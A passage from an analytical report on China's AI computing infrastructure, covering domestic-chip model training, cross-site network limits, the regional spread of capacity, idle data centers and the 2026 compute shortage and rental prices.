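TeleChat2 is the best-documented case of a large model trained in one of the operators' centers. Wang and colleagues report that the team used up to 8,000 Ascend accelerators at 天翼云's Shanghai center. China Telecom originally gave a less precise figure of "tens of thousands" of domestic chips for TeleChat2 and an unnamed trillion-parameter model together, as Jiang reported in *China Telecom say AI model with 1 trillion parameters*. "Tens of thousands" may be a loose translation of 万卡, "ten thousand cards", which Chinese companies use for any cluster of about that size.

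*Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) provides fuller evidence for a trillion-parameter model. It describes a family of models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters, the largest of which China Telecom trained on 8,192 Ascend devices.

| Model | Developer | Year | Chips | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat2-115B | China Telecom | 2024 | Up to 8,000 Ascend | 天翼云's Shanghai center |
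| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei | 2025 | About 6,000 Ascend | Unclear |
| TeleChat3, largest version | China Telecom | 2025 | 8,192 Ascend | Unclear |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | 2026 | More than 50,000 domestic, reportedly Ascend | Unclear |
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | 2026 | 8,192 Ascend 910C | Unclear |

Meituan did not name its chips, but *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (数智前线, 2026) reports that they were Ascends. Meituan's account supports this, since it mentions changes to HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between cards. The pre-training run lasted a little over a month, and the company says instability never forced it to go back and discard work.

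China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters, in late November 2026. It tied for third in the AI agent ranking of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, and came third in the coding ranking, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). That month the company also spent three days livestreaming the status of more than 8,000 Ascend cards during training. Chi and Xu (2026), in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, write that ByteDance has pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips.

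These results made a common objection out of date. On June 17, 2026, Shen (2026) wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips. Meituan released LongCat-2.0 13 days later. A preview version had already become one of the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to AI models. Meituan reported that LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, and listed a score of 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

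### Who can do it without Huawei's engineers?

In 2024, a former SenseTime manager complained that domestic accelerators worked only with certain models. That problem is now less about what the chips can do and more about the labor needed to make models work on them. Huawei assigned several hundred people to help the AI company iFlytek train its Spark models on Ascend chips, and at the peak more than 1,000 engineers worked on it at iFlytek's headquarters, according to 数智前线. Meituan began adapting its software in 2023 and had to write many basic routines that Nvidia customers get ready-made. The TeleChat3 report lists 17 Huawei employees as authors.

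The TeleChat3 team's experience shows why moving a model between chips takes so long. Before one large run, the engineers found that the model learned differently on two kinds of hardware, although its first predictions matched. They compared intermediate values on both systems and traced the problem to weight decay, a setting that slightly shrinks the parameters at each step. The two software frameworks applied it differently. An error like this produces no warning, so a customer who missed it could spend weeks training a worse model.

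China Telecom also designs its models around the chips. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), from the company's Xingchen AGI Lab, explains that the Ascend 910C is strong at multiplying matrices but weaker in other calculations and in memory speed. The engineers therefore chose a network with 45 wide layers over one with 60 narrower layers, which raised training speed by about 10%. A customer who brings a model designed for Nvidia chips does not get this speedup.

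Some developers have decided the effort is not worth it. 数智前线 cites reports that DeepSeek still trained its V4 model on Nvidia chips in 2026 and adapted only inference to Ascend. A large internet company that bought chips from Cambricon, another Chinese designer, told the outlet it used them only for inference.

Local centers can handle smaller jobs more easily and are more likely to attract them. In June 2026 a team from Shenzhen universities and research institutes post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on the city's AI computing platform. Post-training refines a finished model and needs far less computing than pre-training. James reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (2026) that the team used about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. According to the Shenzhen government's announcement, the team reached more than 30%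 of the chips' peak speed.

Even in these cases the chipmakers helped. Huawei staff joined the Shenzhen project. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small image generator on about 80 PFLOPS of accelerators from the Chinese computer maker Sugon, and lists four Sugon employees among the contributors.

### What distance changes

A company in Shanghai can train a model in Inner Mongolia with little inconvenience. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fiber, a delay that does not matter for a training job that runs for a month. Moving the training data is not a serious obstacle either. At about four bytes per token, 10 trillion tokens take up 40 TB, which a 10 Gb/s connection can carry in nine hours.

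Splitting one training run between Shanghai and Inner Mongolia is much harder. If each site holds complete copies of TeleChat2, the sites must exchange 230 GB of gradients at every step. A single 400 Gb/s link takes 4.6 seconds to send this, while a whole step on the 6,144-card cluster took roughly five to seven seconds. The exchange could nearly double the length of the run. Engineers can add links, compress the gradients or exchange them less often, but each fix costs money or risks a worse model.

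In April 2025, China Mobile announced that it had sent data over 5,000 km at 70 Gb/s, according to 中国电子报's *中国移动围绕三大方向发布算力网络十大策源技术* (2025). This was a test of data transfer, not of training across sites. At 70 Gb/s, the 40 TB of training data would arrive in only about 76 minutes, but each exchange of gradients would take 26 seconds.

Inference sends little data, so network delay matters more than the capacity of the link. How much it matters depends on the application. According to Chi and Xu, DeepSeek's inference software running on Huawei chips typically takes 277 milliseconds to produce the first token of an answer to a very long prompt. A chatbot user would barely notice another 20 milliseconds each way, but the same delay could be a problem for a robot or a live voice conversation.

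The government wants network delay between hubs to be at most 20 milliseconds, enough time for light to travel 4,000 km through fiber. Indirect routes and switching equipment use up some of that time. The National Data Administration said in spring 2025 that the hubs had "basically" met the target, as 人民日报 reported in *“东数西算”枢纽节点智算规模占比超八成* (2025). A few months later, a source told Reuters that many western sites still missed it. Both statements could be true, because a fast connection between two hubs doesn't guarantee one to every data center in or around them.

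### Mixed chips and supernodes

Many centers contain several brands of accelerator, and a training run that divides work equally among them is only as fast as the slowest chip. China Mobile's engineers have tried giving each kind of chip a share that matches its speed. 中国电子报 reports that their system works with chips from five vendors and achieves a "speedup ratio" of 94.5%, which presumably means that the mixed cluster loses only about 5% of its chips' combined speed. Without knowing how many cards were used or how large the model was, it is hard to tell whether a run on 10,000 cards would be as efficient.

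Chip and server makers are putting more effort into supernodes. In an ordinary cluster, fast direct links connect only the eight or so cards inside each server, and data going to another server must cross a slower network. A supernode extends the fast links to hundreds of cards. This helps most with the constant exchanges within a layer, which engineers otherwise try to keep inside one server. Lenovo claims an efficiency gain of more than 30% over traditional servers, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026).

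At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Huawei showed a supernode with 1,024 Ascend 950 cards and a peak of 1 EFLOPS in an 8-bit format. Sugon presented a cluster designed for 100,000 domestic cards. Software remains a weakness. An executive at the chipmaker Moore Threads acknowledged that developers could not keep adapting their programs to a different set of tools for each brand of chip.

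Supernodes also make failures more expensive. Another Moore Threads executive, quoted in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026), said that one bad card could halt a machine worth more than 100 million yuan (about $15 million), whereas in the past it affected an eight-card server. Supernodes need far more power and cooling, too. A dense supernode cabinet can draw 48 kilowatts, compared with 6 kilowatts for an ordinary Chinese server cabinet two or three years earlier. Some centers from the 2023–2024 boom would therefore need substantial rebuilding to house supernodes.

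## Where did the capacity end up, and is it used?

Most of the capacity is in the designated hubs, but more than half of it is in eastern China. Many centers had few customers in 2024 and 2025. By late 2026 Chinese companies could not get enough AI computing, yet part of the installed capacity was still idle.

### East or west?

At the end of March 2025, the eight hubs had 215.5 EFLOPS of computing capacity, 80.8% of it intelligent, according to National Data Administration figures reported by 人民日报. That is about 174 EFLOPS of intelligent capacity, nearly twice the official count for the whole country three months earlier. The two counts must use different definitions or number formats, so the hubs' share of the national total can't be calculated from them. At the end of July 2026, the hubs and the three new computing-electricity zones together had more than 85% of national intelligent capacity,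 according to 高 and 向.

Three of the hubs are in the east, so that share does not show how much capacity went west. ITHome's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026) gives the industry ministry's regional breakdown for the end of June 2026. The last column multiplies each share by the national total of 2,185 EFLOPS.

| Region | Share of intelligent capacity | EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| East | 55.9% | 1,221 |
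| Center | 10.6% | 232 |
| West | 32.6% | 712 |
| Northeast | 0.9% | 20 |

Even if every western machine is in a hub or zone, hubs and zones outside the west must hold at least 52% of the national total.

Irene and Nick argue in the ChinaTalk newsletter article *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* (2026) that builders mostly moved capacity to the cheaper outskirts of rich eastern cities, such as the parts of Hebei near Beijing. They cite a provincial ranking based on 2025 data from the industry ministry's research institute: Hebei, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. Seven of the ten are in the east.

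The ministry's breakdown confirms that most capacity is in the east, but "fake" is too strong. The west has about 27% of China's population and 33% of its intelligent capacity. Irene and Nick themselves say that 80% of the country's computing was in the east in 2022. In mid-2026, the east had 56% of intelligent capacity. The comparison is rough because the 2022 figure covers all computing, but it suggests that the west's share has grown.

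### What cheap electricity is worth

Planners justified the program partly by saying that electricity can make up 70% of a data center's operating costs. Irene and Nick object that operating costs leave out the building and the chips. Their colleague Aqib Zakaria estimates that electricity is only about 5% of the total cost of a 400-megawatt facility over three years.

Chinese prices lead to a similar result. China Mobile's data center in Qingyang, the Gansu hub's cluster, pays 0.398 yuan per kilowatt-hour for power, 0.2 to 0.3 yuan less than in the east, according to Chen (2026), *“Token工厂”，为何是甘肃庆阳？*. In the summer of 2026, China Mobile paid just under 335,000 yuan per Ascend card. If a card draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, three years of electricity in Qingyang cost about 15,700 yuan, or less than 5% of the purchase price. Running the card there instead of in the east saves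 only about 1% of its price each year.

Electricity matters much more to a company that rents out racks to tenants who bring their own servers. It pays for the power but not the chips, so the planners' 70% figure fits its situation better. Besides its price advantage, the west has plenty of renewable energy, and the government wants data centers to get 80% of their power from renewable sources by the end of the decade, according to AFP's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026). But north, east and south China had 87.5% of the country's data center specialists in a 2021 survey cited by Irene and Nick.

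### Hohhot, Qingyang and Guizhou

Hohhot is the best evidence that the west also serves users elsewhere. Lian (2026) puts the city's computing capacity at more than 125 EFLOPS, 96% of it intelligent. The article appeared in June 2026 but presents the figure as a result of the 2021–2025 plan, so it probably describes the end of 2025. If the figure is in FP16, Hohhot had about 7.5% of the country's intelligent capacity, far more than a city of fewer than four million people needs. Its tenants include Huawei and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. The city hoped to exceed 400 EFLOPS by the end of 2026. But Hohhot is only about 400 km from Beijing, so its success also fits the argument that builders prefer sites near eastern customers.

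Qingyang is farther from the large eastern cities and had no sizable data center before 2021. Chen reports that China Mobile has since built 27,000 racks there and that equipment fills 85% of them. More than 70 companies use the site, including Alibaba and the AI developers MiniMax and Kimi, and several developers have moved part of their training there. These claims come from China Mobile's own managers. The share of filled racks may be high because the company planned the whole campus at once but built it in stages, as demand appeared.

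Guizhou has been building data centers for longer. Its economy grew by an average of 7.4% a year over the past decade, but its wage growth was the second lowest in the country, researchers at the Taiwanese institute DSET told AFP. They see this as a sign that data centers bring heavy investment in land and equipment but do little for local incomes. Residents near the Gui'an cluster were more positive and credited the centers with a new main road and jobs close to home.

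Guizhou also has one of the heaviest debt burdens of any province. DSET ranked it 30th for its ratio of debt to revenue in 2024. Data centers are only part of the cause, since the province also borrowed heavily for roads and other infrastructure.

### How much stood idle?

In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited reports by two Chinese outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr, that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused. In July 2025, four people told Reuters that utilization was around 20% to 30%, according to Malay Mail's version of the story. The estimates agree, but it is unclear how anyone measured use, and both may come from the same industry talk.

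The state-run newspaper 科技日报 described one center, also discussed by Irene and Nick, whose builders chose a site more than 20 km outside a western city for the cool weather, cheap land and clean energy. Equipment filled less than half of the racks, and utilization of the installed servers was below 30%. Less than about 15% of the planned capacity was therefore in use, while the center cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

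Prices also fell. MIT Technology Review reported that the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had dropped from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000. Local governments and investors also began to abandon projects. Reuters counted 11 canceled projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months to July 2025.

### Why customers stayed away

Many builders had reasons to build whether or not they found customers. According to MIT Technology Review, some investors wanted subsidies, and a large project could help a local official win promotion. Irene and Nick recount that China Economic Weekly found in February 2025 that regions from Ningxia to Guizhou had rushed to build computing parks, assuming users would follow.

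Some of the centers were hard to use because few companies knew how to build a large training cluster. Centers with slow links or several brands of chip could handle only small jobs.

Then demand for training shrank. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that rivaled OpenAI's o1 and had cost far less to develop. Many firms stopped building their own models and adapted DeepSeek's. Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* cites an estimate that only 10% of the 144 companies that registered language models in 2024 were still investing in large-scale training. Companies that only ran finished models wanted smaller data centers near their users. R1 doesn't fully explain the unused capacity, though. Nine months before its release, a government researcher had warned that data centers were being built without regard to demand.

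### New rules and a shared network

The planning commission began a national review of the sector in early 2025. It tightened scrutiny of projects planned after March 20 and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. A person familiar with the policy told Reuters that new projects would also need a signed agreement from a buyer and a minimum level of utilization. The buyer requirement addresses the main cause of the glut, but a local government could satisfy it on paper by having one of its own companies sign.

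Some cities subsidize demand for computing. A new center in Zhengzhou reportedly gave local technology firms free computing vouchers, and Hohhot budgets 50 million yuan a year for vouchers. At November 2026 rents of about 16.5 yuan per card-hour, Hohhot's budget would pay to rent about 345 H100s for a year. If the official total is in FP16, the city's intelligent computing capacity equals that of more than 120,000 H100s.

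The government's larger remedy is a national computing network, which it hopes will put spare machines to use. The industry ministry's *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025), an action plan for linking computing resources, called for common standards by 2026 and for connecting most of the country's public computing capacity by 2028. Each pool of machines is to have an identifier that records its owner, location, type and specifications. *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026), from the ministry's research institute, CAICT, describes how a gateway uses the identifiers to match a customer's request with suitable machines and translates between operators' systems, and how scheduling software then assigns the job. The ministry is also building what it calls a "computing supermarket", according to China Electronics News (2026).

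Officials can monitor far more computing capacity than they can assign. The national platform could schedule 110 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That was 7% of the country's intelligent computing capacity. By July 2026 a national platform was monitoring 1,450 EFLOPS, or 59% of the total, but monitoring does not give others the right to use that capacity.

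An older network for supercomputing centers offers some evidence that sharing helps. The center in Taiyuan uses it to sell capacity that would otherwise be idle. An engineer involved in the project told Huanqiu that the average utilization of the network's members rose by 40% in 2024, but it is unclear whether this is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. Scientific users may also be easier to move between centers than AI companies, which often depend on a particular brand of chip.

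Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, pointed out other obstacles in 中国证券报's *算力网建设序幕拉开* (2026). A scheduler has to match each stage of a job with the right mix of computing and storage, and using machines in the north is wasteful if the data is in the south. Fang Lei, chairman of the computing provider DataCanvas (九章云极), was more optimistic because long-distance links had become cheaper. The annual price of a 100 Gb/s line between Jinan and Beijing had fallen in two years from more than 1 million yuan to between 200,000 and 300,000.

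### The shortage of 2026

By mid-2026 AI computing was scarce. The official rack-up rate of 71.4% for June is a poor measure of this scarcity, because it covers ordinary data centers as well as intelligent ones and does not measure how busy the chips were.

Buyers' complaints are better evidence of the change. Tang told 中国证券报 in June that Tencent did not have enough computing power and that no chipmaker could meet demand. Tencent's capital spending grew by only 3% in 2025, less than planned, mainly because it could not buy enough GPUs. Daily use of AI models in China passed 140 trillion tokens by March 2026, more than a thousand times the level of early 2024. AI agents, which may call a model many times to finish one task, caused much of the growth. They accounted for more than 95% of use on the agent platform run by the computing company Infinigence (无问芯穹).

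The supply of Nvidia chips tightened at the same time. *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs* (Huang, 2026) reports an analysis that found that restricted access to high-end chips was the most serious cost problem for Chinese data centers. Renting chips abroad also became harder. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that in November Nvidia was imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on partners that rent out its chips overseas.

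Rents began to rise in the second half of the year. 中财网's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026), a summary of brokers' research, gives prices for the Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei region. These can be checked against the national index in Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026), which stood at 16.535 yuan per H100-equivalent card-hour on November 20. At that rate, eight cards running all month would cost about 95,000 yuan.

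| Date | Monthly rent for an eight-H100 server (yuan) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the boom | About 180,000 | MIT Technology Review |
| Early 2025 | 75,000 | MIT Technology Review |
| June 2026 | 65,000 | 中财网 |
| November 2026 | 96,000 | 中财网 |
| November 20, 2026 | About 95,000 | Calculated from the index in Yicai Global |

The rent rose by 48% in five months, although it was still about half of its peak. Any increase is striking for a chip that came out in 2022. Rents also rose outside China. Nvidia reported that renewed multi-year rental contracts for chips of the H100's generation cost up to twice as much as before, according to Zhang (2026), in *英伟达GPU租赁价格上涨，摩尔、寒武纪、壁仞等国产算力股走强*.

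In one sign of a reversal, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers on the world market in recent weeks. The surplus may not help Chinese customers. If the US license requirement of November 19 pushes them out of overseas data centers, rents could fall abroad and rise in China.

### Idle machines during a shortage

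Capacity can sit idle during a shortage because one machine often cannot replace another. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, described several mismatches in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). A center may be the wrong size for a customer's job. Machines that are overloaded at peak hours are mostly idle at night, and customers have no reason to shift their work without cheaper night rates. Places with cheap power often lack customers.

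These problems are worst at the small, older centers. A site with a few hundred cards is too small to train a large model, and if its network connection is poor, it can't serve users in distant cities well either. Moving a model to different chips also takes so much work that a customer in Shanghai who is short of Nvidia cards may have no use for another company's idle cards in Gansu.

Even rented cards can sit idle. Fang told 中国证券报 that most customers, other than developers of foundation models, rarely use more than 20% of the GPU capacity they rent for a single purpose. He compared them to someone who rents a car for a month and drives it for two or three days. Zheng therefore wants operators to report how much productive work their cards do, as well as how many are installed and how many are rented out.

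DataCanvas tries to solve the problem by billing customers for the computing they use. It charges 18 yuan for 312 TFLOPS sustained for an hour, the peak speed of an A100. At that rate, an hour at an H100's peak speed would cost about 57 yuan, more than three times the rental index. Paying by use is therefore cheaper only for customers who would keep a rented card less than about 29% busy. By Fang's account, most customers are in that group, although he has an interest in saying so.

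Xia Lixue, chief executive of Infinigence, which sells software for using mixed chips more efficiently, said in June 2026 that average utilization at China's intelligent computing centers was below 60%. A year earlier, Reuters' sources had put it at 20% to 30%. Utilization may have risen a lot, but it is impossible to tell whether it did, or by how much, without knowing how each figure was measured.

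Little public information exists about what happened to individual idle centers. Sixth Tone compares them to the fiber-optic cables that American companies laid during the internet boom of the 1990s, most of which sat unused for years before Google and Netflix needed them. The comparison works for the buildings and their power connections, but less well for the accelerators, which lose much of their value within a few years as faster ones come out.
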